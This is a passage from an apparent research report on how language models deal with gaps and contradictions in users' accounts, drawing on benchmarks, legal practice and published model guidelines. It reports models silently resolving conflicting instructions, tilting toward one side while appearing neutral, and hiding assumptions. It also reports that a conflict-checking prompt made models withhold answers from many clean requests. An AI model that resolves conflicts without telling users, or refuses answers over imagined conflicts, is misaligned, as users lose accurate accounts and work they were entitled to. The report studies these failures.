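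These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most real accounts lack more than one fact. Huang and colleagues extended the puzzles to as many as four missing facts, added problems from biology and medicine, and tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the logic problems, the models called an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When two were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. No model identified both missing facts in more than 40% of those problems, or all three in more than 20% of the problems missing three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

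Models also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. Success depended more on persistence when more facts were missing. The correlation between a model's success and the number of turns it took rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 in the hardest logic problems. A wasted first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, such conversations ended with enough information almost as often as those that began with a useful question, within five percentage points. A model should therefore check after every reply whether it has enough information to answer, and keep asking if it does not.

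In the game of twenty questions, the models' early questions ruled out most of the possibilities, but their later ones also often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained. In the painkiller case, a model might quickly establish that the user takes "something for my heart" and then not ask whether that is warfarin, low-dose aspirin or a blood-pressure tablet, although the choice of painkiller depends on the answer.

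### Interviewing patients

A model can get the diagnosis right without asking good questions. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a mid-sized model chose the right answer in 60% to 70% of cases from the incomplete initial information alone. Some newer tests therefore score the interview itself.

In *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models interviewed simulated patients based on the hospital records of 437 people. The models asked one question at a time, up to a limit, and then gave a diagnosis and treatment plan. An AI evaluator counted specific failures, and doctors checked its work. The table shows five of the models.

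| Model | Questioning skill (out of 5) | Repeated questions | Left out past medical history | Did not address uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 1% | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.98 | 2% | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 6% | 67% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.85 | 6% | 66% | 97% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (a medical model) | 4.43 | 52% | 62% | 92% |

The score for questioning skill penalizes repeated or unclear questions but not a failure to ask about a relevant illness, so GPT-5.5 could score 4.99 while leaving out the patient's medical history in 93% of cases. The limit on questions explains some of these omissions, because models couldn't ask about everything. It explains less well why models ignored uncertain answers, since a vague reply uses up a question and gives the model little information unless it follows up. In the painkiller case, a model with these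 habits would ask a clear question about warfarin, receive the answer "I think I stopped that one", and go on to another topic without checking.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with six psychiatrists and psychologists at interviewing simulated patients by text. Each clinician had 20 minutes for one interview, and GPT-4o conducted ten interviews with a similar number of messages. GPT-4o uncovered 88% of the relevant facts about the patient's history and circumstances, compared with 39% for the clinicians. It also detected the hidden safety concern in nine of ten interviews, compared with three of six for the clinicians, but it got useful detail in only three of those nine, compared with two of the clinicians' three. In six of its interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it. For example, after one patient said they sometimes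 got tired of everything, GPT-4o next asked about concentration.

The numbers are tiny, GPT-4o is an old model, and typing for 20 minutes puts clinicians at a disadvantage when their usual intake interview takes more than an hour. Still, the pattern matches Niu and colleagues' results. The models covered a list of topics efficiently but did not stop to ask a follow-up question when an answer called for one.

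### Interviewing legal clients

Legal clients add a further difficulty because they often arrive with a theory of their own case. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used simulated clients built from 461 Chinese and US court cases. Each client told the story as that party believed it, while the benchmark's judges also had the court's findings. A model had up to ten turns to interview the client before writing a legal memo.

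GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, gathered 84% of the facts in the case but met only 58% of the experts' requirements for follow-up and verification questions. GLM-5.1 gathered 77% of the facts and met 36% of the requirements. A model can collect many facts by letting a client talk, but it has to ask questions to learn whether the client can prove them. In one typical failure, the model accepted the client's theory, asked questions that invited the client to confirm it, and wrote the unsupported conclusion into the memo. A lawyer would have asked what evidence there was and what the other side would say.

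The models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to elaborate than with cooperative ones. Good questions matter most with these clients because they volunteer less information.

LexPilot tested newer models against a less strict standard. Zhang, Li and colleagues required each model to ask about an incomplete case, gave it two attempts, and counted a success if at least one question concerned the central dispute and could be answered from the case facts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 74% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73% and MiniMax-M3 in 61%. Asking generally improved the models' predictions of the verdict, but they were still on average 24% less accurate, in relative terms, than predictions from complete accounts.

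## Telling the user that two statements conflict

People who contradict themselves usually don't realise it. If the model in the painkiller case only asks "Are you taking warfarin?", the user may answer correctly and never learn that they had said they took no regular medicines. Flagging the conflict would show them the mistake. In tests, most models did not flag conflicts, even when they could identify them on request. Courts and asylum authorities have rules about raising a contradiction with the person concerned, which help show how a model should word a flag and when it should not give one.

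### Detecting conflicts that are stated openly

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested models on instructions that no reply could fully satisfy. They wrote 100 simple requests, such as one for an email asking a software developer for a demonstration, and had GPT-4o add requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote requirements that contradicted these, so that one email had to contain both exactly five sentences and at least ten. Student annotators corrected the results and rewrote vague conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". The researchers added the contradictory requirements to the end of the instructions, which produced 864 instructions with one conflict each and further sets with up to six.

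In the first test, the researchers asked each model outright whether an instruction contained conflicting requirements. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. A model that always answered yes would have averaged about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's 67.1% shows almost no ability to tell conflicting instructions from clean ones. Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its points through false alarms. Its scores imply that it caught about 99% of the conflicts but also reported conflicts in 26 of the 100 clean instructions.

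Most of the stronger models were worse at spotting a conflict between two different kinds of requirement, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" and a required opening phrase that contains it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind and 74.6% when they were of different kinds. The difference for Sonnet 4.5 was only about one point.

### What models do without a prompt to check

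He and colleagues then gave six models the conflicting instructions as ordinary requests, and GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 replies by how they dealt with the conflict. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the conflict most often, in 45% of cases, asking the user to clarify in 36% and naming the conflict but resolving it itself in 9%.

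Models that were good at detecting conflicts did not reliably disclose them. DeepSeek-R1 had the best detection score but mostly answered without mentioning the conflict. When asked, Qwen2.5-32B recognised nearly every instruction with more than two conflicts, yet it hardly ever mentioned a conflict in its replies. The exact share of replies counted as disclosing a conflict depends partly on which model judges them. In a sample of 100 Qwen replies, GPT-4o found no disclosure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found some in 11.

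Models also followed the new requirement more often when it came after the original one than when it came before. A model that resolves a conflict without telling the user therefore tends to favour whatever the user typed last.

Conflicts as open as these are the easy kind. Newer models recognised only about a fifth of the implicit ones in UC-Bench.

### The same gap with conflicting roles

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of conflict in *Silent Arbitration*. They gave five small or mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two opposed roles at once in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. They used eight pairs of roles, including a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest.

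When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies. When they carried out ordinary tasks in those roles, they stated it in only 22% of replies, hinted at some tension in 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%. In the painkiller case, a hint might be "Check with a pharmacist if you take blood thinners," which is sound advice but leaves out that the user has already mentioned taking one.

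The models took one side in 45% of the task replies, blended both sides in 30% and presented each in turn in 23%. They declined to answer, or asked which role to follow, in only 2%. Of the blended replies for the buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer, although a reader would probably have taken them for a fair compromise.

This is weaker evidence about users' accounts than ConInstruct provides. The conflict came from the developer's instructions, so the models may have had less reason to mention it to the user. Most of the prompts also told the model to answer as a single person, which discourages it from discussing the roles. The results also depended on the judge model, since a second one labelled acknowledgment differently.

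### Why models that can detect a conflict don't mention it

Both studies tested whether models could recognise the conflicts, and found that failure to recognise them explains only part of the gap. Small models often failed to recognise them, but Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1 usually recognised them when asked and still answered without mentioning them.

However, a model that finds a conflict when asked may not have noticed it while writing an email, because it may compare the requirements only when told to. He et al. came closest to testing this when they added a prompt that told four older models to check for conflicts and to stop and ask if they found any. The table shows how often the models asked for clarification.

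| Model | One conflict, no added prompt | One conflict, with the prompt | No conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The prompt worked, but it told the models both to look for conflicts and to report them, so the result doesn't show whether they had previously missed the conflicts or noticed them without reporting them. Neither study separated these explanations, which researchers could do by telling one group of models to check for conflicts, without saying what to do about them, and another to mention any they happen to notice.

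The last column shows why developers should not simply adopt this prompt. If 5% of requests contained a conflict, then out of 1,000 requests GPT-4o would question 48 of the 50 that had one and about 380 of the 950 that did not, so only about one in nine of its questions would be justified. The prompt also told models not to carry out the task when they found a conflict, so each false alarm left the user without an answer. A prompt that let the model answer and mention the conflict would do less harm when the model was wrong, but the researchers did not test one.

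The framing of a prompt also affects how a model handles a conflict. Lee and colleagues found that models more often presented the two sides separately when the prompt described two personas held at once, and more often took one side when it merged the traits without naming the roles. The effect was almost nine times as large as that of ordinary rewording. The researchers did not test whether the instruction to answer as one person suppressed disclosure.

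Some models also disclosed conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% of cases with five or six. Each extra conflict is another chance to notice something. If every conflict had the same independent chance of prompting a comment, a 32% rate with one or two conflicts would imply about 76% with five or six. The increase can therefore be explained without assuming that the model speaks up only when an instruction is obviously broken.

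Training may also play a part, though neither study examined it. If the people or programs that score replies during training rate a finished email above a question about it, models will learn to finish the email rather than ask.

### Rules for putting a contradiction to a person

English courts have long dealt with a related problem. In 1891, a Hampstead solicitor named Dunn drew up a document in which residents authorised him to take their neighbour, Browne, before the magistrates for annoying them. Browne sued for libel and argued that the document was a sham. Residents testified that they really had wanted Dunn to act for them. Browne's lawyers did not challenge them on this point but later asked the jury to disbelieve them.

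In the House of Lords judgment reproduced in Sterling Law's *Browne v Dunn (1893) 6 R 67*, Lord Herschell held that a lawyer who means to dispute a witness's truthfulness must, in fairness, raise the point while the witness can still explain. The lawyer need not do so if the witness has already had unmistakable notice of the challenge.

The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in 2023 in *TUI v Griffiths*. Peter Griffiths had fallen ill on a package holiday in Turkey, and an expert's report blamed the hotel's food or drink. TUI, the travel company, chose not to cross-examine the expert, then attacked his reasoning at the end of the trial. The court held that Griffiths had not had a fair trial and that the rule covers challenges to a witness's accuracy as well as their honesty. One reason for the rule is fairness to the witness and to the side that called them. Another is that the witness's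 explanation helps the judge assess the evidence. The second reason applies most directly to a chat model, which may need the user's explanation to work out which statement is true.

United States federal courts have a narrower rule for when a lawyer wants to use a document or another witness to prove that a witness previously told a different story. Under the current text of *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement*, in force since December 2024, the witness must normally have a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement first. Previously, that chance could come after the other evidence. The committee that drafted the change noted that a witness may admit the inconsistency, which can make further proof unnecessary. Judges can still change the order or waive the requirement. Crushendo's study aid *FRE 613 Prior Statements* lists this version as current to 5 November 2026.

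Article 12 of the EU's Asylum Procedure Regulation entitles asylum applicants to explain missing elements, inconsistencies or contradictions during the main interview. Article 14 usually lets them correct mistranslations and misunderstandings in the record before officials decide the case. If there is doubt about what an applicant said, the audio recording takes precedence over the written record. The package of laws that includes this regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026).

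Physicians for Human Rights advises clinicians who assess claims of torture to ask the person to clarify inconsistencies where possible, and to explore the possible reasons in detail. This advice is in its curriculum based on the Istanbul Protocol, the United Nations manual for investigating and documenting torture. If the person cannot clarify, the clinician should look for other evidence that supports or refutes the story. Someone may be unable to give dates or identify the perpetrators but still give a broad outline that stays consistent over time. A clinician who suspects fabrication should consider why the person might invent or exaggerate, and may refer the person to a colleague for a second opinion. If the suspicion remains, both clinicians should record it.

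These rules are based on fairness and professional experience, and the texts cite no experiments showing that the rules make decisions more accurate. Unlike a judge, a chat model also does not decide the user's case and cannot always wait for an explanation. It can instead point out the conflict while giving a provisional answer.

### How to word a flag

These practices and the evidence on why people contradict themselves suggest a four-part flag. Neither He and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared wordings, so their tests don't show that this flag works better than others.

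The model should first quote or closely paraphrase both statements. A vague remark such as "Some of your information seems inconsistent" leaves the user to search the conversation for the problem. A model trying to help has no reason to hold back the earlier statement, though a lawyer testing a hostile witness may. Rule 613(a), as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets a lawyer in a US federal court question a witness about an earlier statement without showing it to them. The model should also avoid taking a side. "You said you take no medicines, but you're on warfarin" assumes the second statement is true.

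Next, the model tells the user what depends on the answer, as it would with any clarifying question. The rule in *Browne v Dunn* similarly applies to points that matter to the case.

The third part is an innocent explanation, which makes it easier for the user to admit a mistake. An Australian case shows why a model should not suggest more than the evidence supports. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Inferences*, a guide for judges, describes a solicitor whose evidence about the date of some instructions was disputed. The opposing lawyer suggested that he was mistaken but did not accuse him of making it up. The appeal court let the finding of a mistake stand, but one of its judges thought that the trial judge could not go further and doubt the solicitor's honesty. A contradiction is a very poor sign of lying, so a model has even less reason to hint that the user is lying.

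An innocent explanation for the conflict can also lead the user toward one answer. If the model mentions only that people forget long-standing prescriptions, it implies that the user does take warfarin. The model can avoid this by explaining how either statement could be mistaken, or by offering no explanation.

Finally, the model invites a correction and acknowledges that it may have misread the user. For example, one of the messages may have been about their mother's prescription. Asylum applicants have the right to correct the record of their interview for the same reason, since an apparent contradiction may come from the interpreter or note-taker.

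The model might write: "Earlier you wrote that you take no regular medicines, and later that you're taking your warfarin as usual. Whether you take warfarin affects which painkillers are safe for you. People often don't count a tablet they've taken for years, and medicine names are easy to mix up. Are you taking warfarin at the moment, or have I misread one of your messages?" The model should also advise the user to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin until they know whether they are taking warfarin.

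Someone typing on a phone may prefer a shorter version: "You mentioned your warfarin, and earlier you said you take no regular medicines. Are you taking it now? It affects which painkillers are safe." This drops the innocent explanation but keeps the two statements, the reason for asking and a question the user can answer.

When a user's requirements conflict, the model seldom needs to suggest an innocent explanation, because a question about the length of an email is unlikely to make anyone feel accused. It mainly needs to set out the options clearly. The ConInstruct email with two incompatible sentence counts also had to open both with "I hope this message finds you well" and with an apology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described both conflicts accurately but offered only two choices, a five-sentence email with the greeting or a longer one with the apology. The user might have wanted a five-sentence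 email that opened with the apology, so the model should have asked about length and opening separately.

### When a flag is pedantic or harmful

Pointing out a conflict is pedantic if the user's answer would change nothing. *TUI v Griffiths* makes a similar exception for minor side issues where fairness does not require an explanation. If a user reports knee pain "for about three weeks" and later "for nearly a month", the advice will usually be the same, so the model need not mention the discrepancy. It could matter, though, if a doctor would treat the pain differently after a certain number of weeks.

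The model should also check whether it can satisfy both statements. If a user asks for a "brief" reply of 150 to 200 words, the model does not need to ask for clarification, because a 150-word reply meets both requirements. It also does not need to remind users of the old version of a statement they have explicitly revised.

When an account has many small discrepancies, the model should raise only the one or two that affect its advice. A list of ten would take a long time to answer and could feel like an interrogation. Similarly, the Judicial Commission of NSW advises that a lawyer who relies on multiple inconsistencies to challenge a witness may not have to put every one to the witness, unless there is a separate ground for disbelief. If the user gives a clear explanation, the model should accept it for the purpose of the conversation unless new evidence casts doubt on it.

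In an emergency, pointing out a contradiction can do harm by delaying advice. If a user who may be on warfarin has just hit their head, the model should first tell them to get urgent medical help. It can mention the contradiction afterwards, so that the user can give the hospital the right list of medicines.

Models should take particular care when pointing out conflicts in accounts of traumatic events. Suppose an asylum seeker asks a model to help write a statement and gives two different dates for an arrest. Failing to mention the discrepancy could hurt the applicant, because an official may find it later. But bluntly listing contradictions may sound like disbelief, and pressing for an exact date may lead the applicant to guess. The model can point out the two dates, explain that the interviewer may ask about them, and ask whether the applicant knows which is right. If they don't, the statement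 should say that they are unsure. The model should not choose a date to make the story consistent, since that could turn an honest lapse of memory into a false statement.

Quoting an old message can also expose something private. A model with stored memories might notice that a user who now says they don't drink said months ago that they drank a bottle of wine every night. If someone else can see the screen, quoting the earlier message could embarrass or endanger the user. When the fact matters, as it does for the safe dose of paracetamol, the model can ask how much alcohol the user currently drinks without repeating that message. The model still gets the fact it needs, although the user doesn't see the two statements together.

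## Going ahead on an assumption

A model that goes ahead without asking has to choose which version of the user's account to act on and whether to tell the user which one it chose. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on this, and both usually prefer that the model attempt the task rather than ask a question. In tests, models that went ahead with too little information often missed what the user needed, usually without stating their assumptions.

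### Ways to choose an interpretation

| What the model follows | In the warfarin case | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The latest statement | Treats the user as taking warfarin and recommends paracetamol | The conflict concerns facts, which do not depend on what the user typed last |
| The likeliest reading | Recommends paracetamol if the user probably takes warfarin | The less likely reading is much more dangerous to ignore |
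| The safest option | Recommends paracetamol | No option is safe on every reading, or the safe one does little good |
| Each reading separately | Gives one recommendation for a person on warfarin and another for a person who is not | There are too many cases, or the user cannot tell which one applies |

The first three approaches all lead to paracetamol here, but only because of the details of the case. If the user had written "I take no regular medicines" after mentioning the warfarin, a model that followed the latest statement would have recommended ibuprofen.

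OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also treats requests and facts differently. A user's later instruction replaces an earlier one it contradicts. But contradictory information may mean that the user "mistyped or misremembered something", and the model should then lean towards asking before it does anything with significant downsides.

Following the most likely reading works when either mistake would do about the same harm. But suppose there were only a 10% chance that warfarin was involved. With the losses used earlier, ibuprofen would have an expected loss of 10 and paracetamol 1.8, so a model that had to answer at once should still plan for the less likely reading. The most likely reading for people in general may also not be the most likely one for a particular user. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get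 Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that a model with little else to go on falls back on what an average user would want. It then confidently answers the wrong question for anyone who wants something else.

Sometimes no assumption is safe to act on. Suppose a user has given conflicting accounts of whether a box of warfarin was prescribed to them or to their mother, and asks whether to take tonight's tablet. Skipping it could raise the risk of a clot if the warfarin is theirs, and taking it could cause bleeding if it is their mother's. The model should ask whose prescription it is, or send the user to a pharmacist, rather than guess.

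Answering each case separately works only if users can tell which case is theirs. A user who doesn't think of warfarin as a medicine might read "If you take no regular medicines, you can use ibuprofen" and take the ibuprofen. The model should therefore name warfarin in the "if" clause. An agent can draft two versions of an email, but it often can't cover both cases. For example, it should not cancel two hotel bookings to be sure of cancelling the right one.

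### What makes a stated assumption useful

A stated assumption lets the user catch a wrong guess if they notice it, understand it and can easily correct it. "Assuming you take warfarin" is better than "Assuming you're in good health", which is too vague because someone who has taken warfarin for years may feel perfectly healthy. The assumption should appear next to the recommendation that depends on it, where a person skimming the reply will see it.

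How easily the user can correct the assumption depends largely on when they see it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists its plan, which includes non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit that the user never mentioned, and asks for corrections. In another, the user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover any they still need. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show a plan at the start, and the user can redirect it while it is still working.

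An assumption deep inside a long report is much harder to correct. Wen and colleagues point out that a user who discovers the missing detail only after reading the report has to work out what went wrong, reword the question and run the research again.

The model should also avoid treating silence as agreement. Suppose it recommends paracetamol "assuming you take warfarin", and the user replies, "How many can I take?" The user may have accepted the assumption or skipped over it. Liu and colleagues report that models often take a partial follow-up like this as confirmation of what they had assumed. Their system learned from failed conversations to treat a user as dissatisfied with the previous solution unless the user explicitly approved it. That rule is too strict for everyday chat, but a model should at least maintain its warning about ibuprofen until the user says whether they take warfarin.

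Naming the assumption may also help the model recover from a mistake, because the user can see the assumption and point to it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when told where it is.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's advice to its models has moved from asking questions towards a mixture of asking, making assumptions and limiting damage. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the spec in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By February 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In September 2025, OpenAI added principles requiring agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user and minimise side effects,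 especially irreversible ones.

The October 2025 version combines these ideas. The model should first try to fill gaps from the context, files or the web. Unless a wrong assumption would be too costly or the task is too unclear, it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would improve the answer. Where possible, it should ask its questions while making a start on the work. The examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

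| Request | What the model should do | What OpenAI counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester | Asking which Rochester before answering |
| The roster of "the giants", with no other context | Ask which of three teams the user means | Giving the San Francisco Giants' roster |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories | Writing a generic card |
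| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guessing that it is ibuprofen, or just declining |

"Rochester" and "the giants" are both ambiguous, but OpenAI wants the model to guess only for "Rochester", probably because one Rochester is a much more common meaning, while "the giants" could plausibly mean any of several teams. If the model's memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco team, it can answer directly. The pill example is closest to the warfarin case, because a wrong guess could lead someone to take the wrong drug.

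The rules also differ in whether developers and users can override them. The advice on assumptions and questions is a "guideline", which they can override, even implicitly. For example, a developer who wants only working code can expect the model to choose a reasonable setting without asking. But the principles on scope and side effects are "root" rules, which they cannot override, as is the instruction to seek confirmation before a high-stakes action when the user's information is contradictory.

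In the painkiller case, these rules support a single reply that recommends paracetamol, states the assumption and asks about warfarin. OpenAI cautions that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

The company has updated the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. According to its release notes, the August version has clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on assumptions or contradictions, though they also refer to small unspecified edits.

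### Anthropic's system prompts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it added a section on acting versus clarifying to the published system prompt of its Claude chat apps. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main points. According to the section, when minor details are missing, the user typically wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it cannot answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot an attachment. If a tool such as a search engine or calendar might supply the detail, Claude should try it before asking.

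The version dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has no such section. It has a shorter rule that Claude should ask at most one question per reply and try to "address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". The April rule may still apply, because Claude also receives unpublished instructions for particular features and tools, as Willison (2026) explains in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

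The November prompt makes an exception for children's medicines. If a user asks about a medicine for a child and gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If it cannot find the product's label, it should not give a dose from memory. For content directed at minors, Claude must not assume anything unstated that would make a request seem safer than it is as written. Anthropic therefore restricts guessing where it considers a mistake especially serious. The medicine rule would not cover the warfarin case, because it applies only when the user explicitly mentions a child.

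The prompt tells Claude to make an attempt but, unlike OpenAI's rules, does not tell it to name the assumption behind the attempt, so a model could follow the instruction and still resolve a contradiction without telling the user. The prompt also tells Claude that it should generally not quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because doing so can seem rude. This discourages Claude from repeating the two conflicting statements, which is the clearest way to flag a contradiction. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, but developers who want their models to flag contradictions would do better to state that exception explicitly.

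### Whether to ask or attempt by default

ConInstruct, by He and colleagues, describes asking for clarification as the most desirable response to conflicting instructions. No response can meet two incompatible requirements, and only the user can choose which one to drop. If the model guesses without saying so, the user also has to find any error. Wen and colleagues add that the people who most need a research agent often know too little about the subject to realise what their question leaves out.

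The argument for going ahead on an assumption is that questions burden users. Liu and colleagues consider early assumptions a rational strategy, because training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, and users typically expect a provisional answer straight away. OpenAI argues that trivial questions waste people's time, and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct. It also warns that if an agent seeks approval for every small step, users may start to approve everything automatically. Asking too often could therefore make a model's important questions less effective.

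Users disagree as well. Some programmers who discussed Anthropic's April change online wanted the model to ask first. One had told their agents to ask instead of assuming, and reported less work to undo or redo. Another requires the agent to interview them and save the answers in a file before it makes a plan. These are a few volunteered opinions, and a wrong guess wastes an unusual amount of work in long coding tasks. On the other hand, OpenAI shortened some of its models' thinking time in January 2026 after finding that users preferred faster responses. This shows that people dislike waiting, but not that they would prefer a wrong answer to a question.

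The two sides disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Anthropic's April rule concerns minor details, and OpenAI makes an exception for serious mistakes, whereas He and colleagues wrote instructions that no reply could satisfy. Both sides could accept that a question is worth asking when the answer would improve the result enough to justify the interruption, but they differ over how often that happens.

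A model has more reason to ask about a contradiction than about most gaps. Knowing what people usually want helps it fill a gap; for example, most travellers would accept a non-stop flight. That knowledge is much less help in working out which of two conflicting statements a user got wrong.

### Research agents that assume

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when agents go ahead with an incomplete research question. They took questions from three benchmarks and had a language model remove limits on scope or preferences about the answer, or replace technical terms with general ones. Another version of each question lacked every such detail. Three agents answered the complete and incomplete versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers against the needs expressed in the complete question.

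The table shows results for ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks. The last three columns describe the agents' responses to the least detailed version. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, least detailed version | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
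| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Across the three benchmarks, scores on the least detailed questions were 26% to 65% lower than on the complete ones. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because no agent could reliably meet requirements it had never seen. Scores fell less when only one kind of detail was missing, and missing preferences generally lowered them less than missing scope or technical terms.

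Readers would find these failures hard to spot. In the tests of citation quality, the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before, even when the reports addressed the wrong question. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other omissions were harmless. When the researchers removed the severity from a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema, the agent still covered severe disease and kept its perfect score.

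The agents probably drew their assumptions from what they had learned in training. With the least detailed questions, fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more appeared in neither the question nor any document the agent had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers could use a rise in such terms as a sign that the question is incomplete.

Stating an assumption did not lead to better answers. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated one lost more points than agents that showed no sign of noticing a problem. Wen and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents may notice an omission mainly when it is serious, and that serious omissions are harder to fill by guessing. The main benefit of stating an assumption is that the user can correct it, but the test included no user to do so and did not measure how much a correction would have helped.

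### Models that assume too early in a conversation

A user can supply missing details later in a chat, but a model that has already answered may not use them well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and colleagues, tested this in simulated chats with 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

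In one example, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will answer 3 hours. Once it has that rate, it should calculate that 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If it keeps its first answer, it will be wrong even though it now has all the facts.

Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. It came mostly from unreliability, as the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task widened, while the best attempts became only slightly worse. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to write long replies, propose full solutions too soon, fill in missing details wrongly and then rely too much on their earlier attempts.

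They expect models to do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always ended up supplying enough information. Liu and colleagues argue that the simulation also biases the results in the other direction, because the simulated user did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas real users often reword a request until they get what they want. It is therefore uncertain how well the 25-point drop reflects everyday use, although Liu and colleagues found the same problem in newer models such as GPT-5.2.

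The two groups also disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues emphasise the models' unreliability and urge developers to improve it. Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They divide success into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is the right response and I is something the user might want. The sum covers every possible I. Suppose a model works out the user's aim 60% of the time, succeeds at 95% of those tasks, and always fails when it gets the aim wrong. Its overall success rate is 57%, and perfect execution would raise it only to 60%. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models or better training alone cannot close the gap. They add a second model, a "mediator", which uses lessons from earlier failed conversations to rewrite the user's messages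 as one complete instruction. They report that this substantially reduced the losses.

Their argument is convincing when a needed fact is still missing, but in the snowball problem the model has every fact by the last message. Later evidence also suggests that training can help more than they allow. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a gradually revealed request as they would to the complete one. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, which suggests that most of the loss in such tests comes from behavior that developers can change.

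That training cannot help when the user never supplies the missing fact. In the sample of UK medical conversations, most people who left something out of their first message never mentioned any further symptoms. A model that gave them a provisional answer and waited for the rest would have kept relying on its first assumption.

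## Scoring which response a model chooses

To test how a model handles faulty accounts, researchers need accounts with known faults and near-identical accounts without them. If every test account were faulty, a model that questioned every user would get full marks. The scoring must also allow for replies that do several things at once, such as warning, asking and answering.

### Building the test accounts

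The simplest method is to write a complete, consistent account and change one thing. Suppose a 40-year-old man has had an inflamed left knee for about three weeks. He writes that paracetamol has not helped and that he has no allergies or other illnesses and takes no regular medicines. He asks whether he can try ibuprofen.

| Version | Change | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | None | Says that he can, at the dose on the packet |
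| Contradiction | Adds "I took my warfarin as usual this morning" | Raises the conflict or asks about warfarin, and advises against ibuprofen for now |
| Gap | Removes the statement about regular medicines | Asks what he takes, or makes the advice depend on it |
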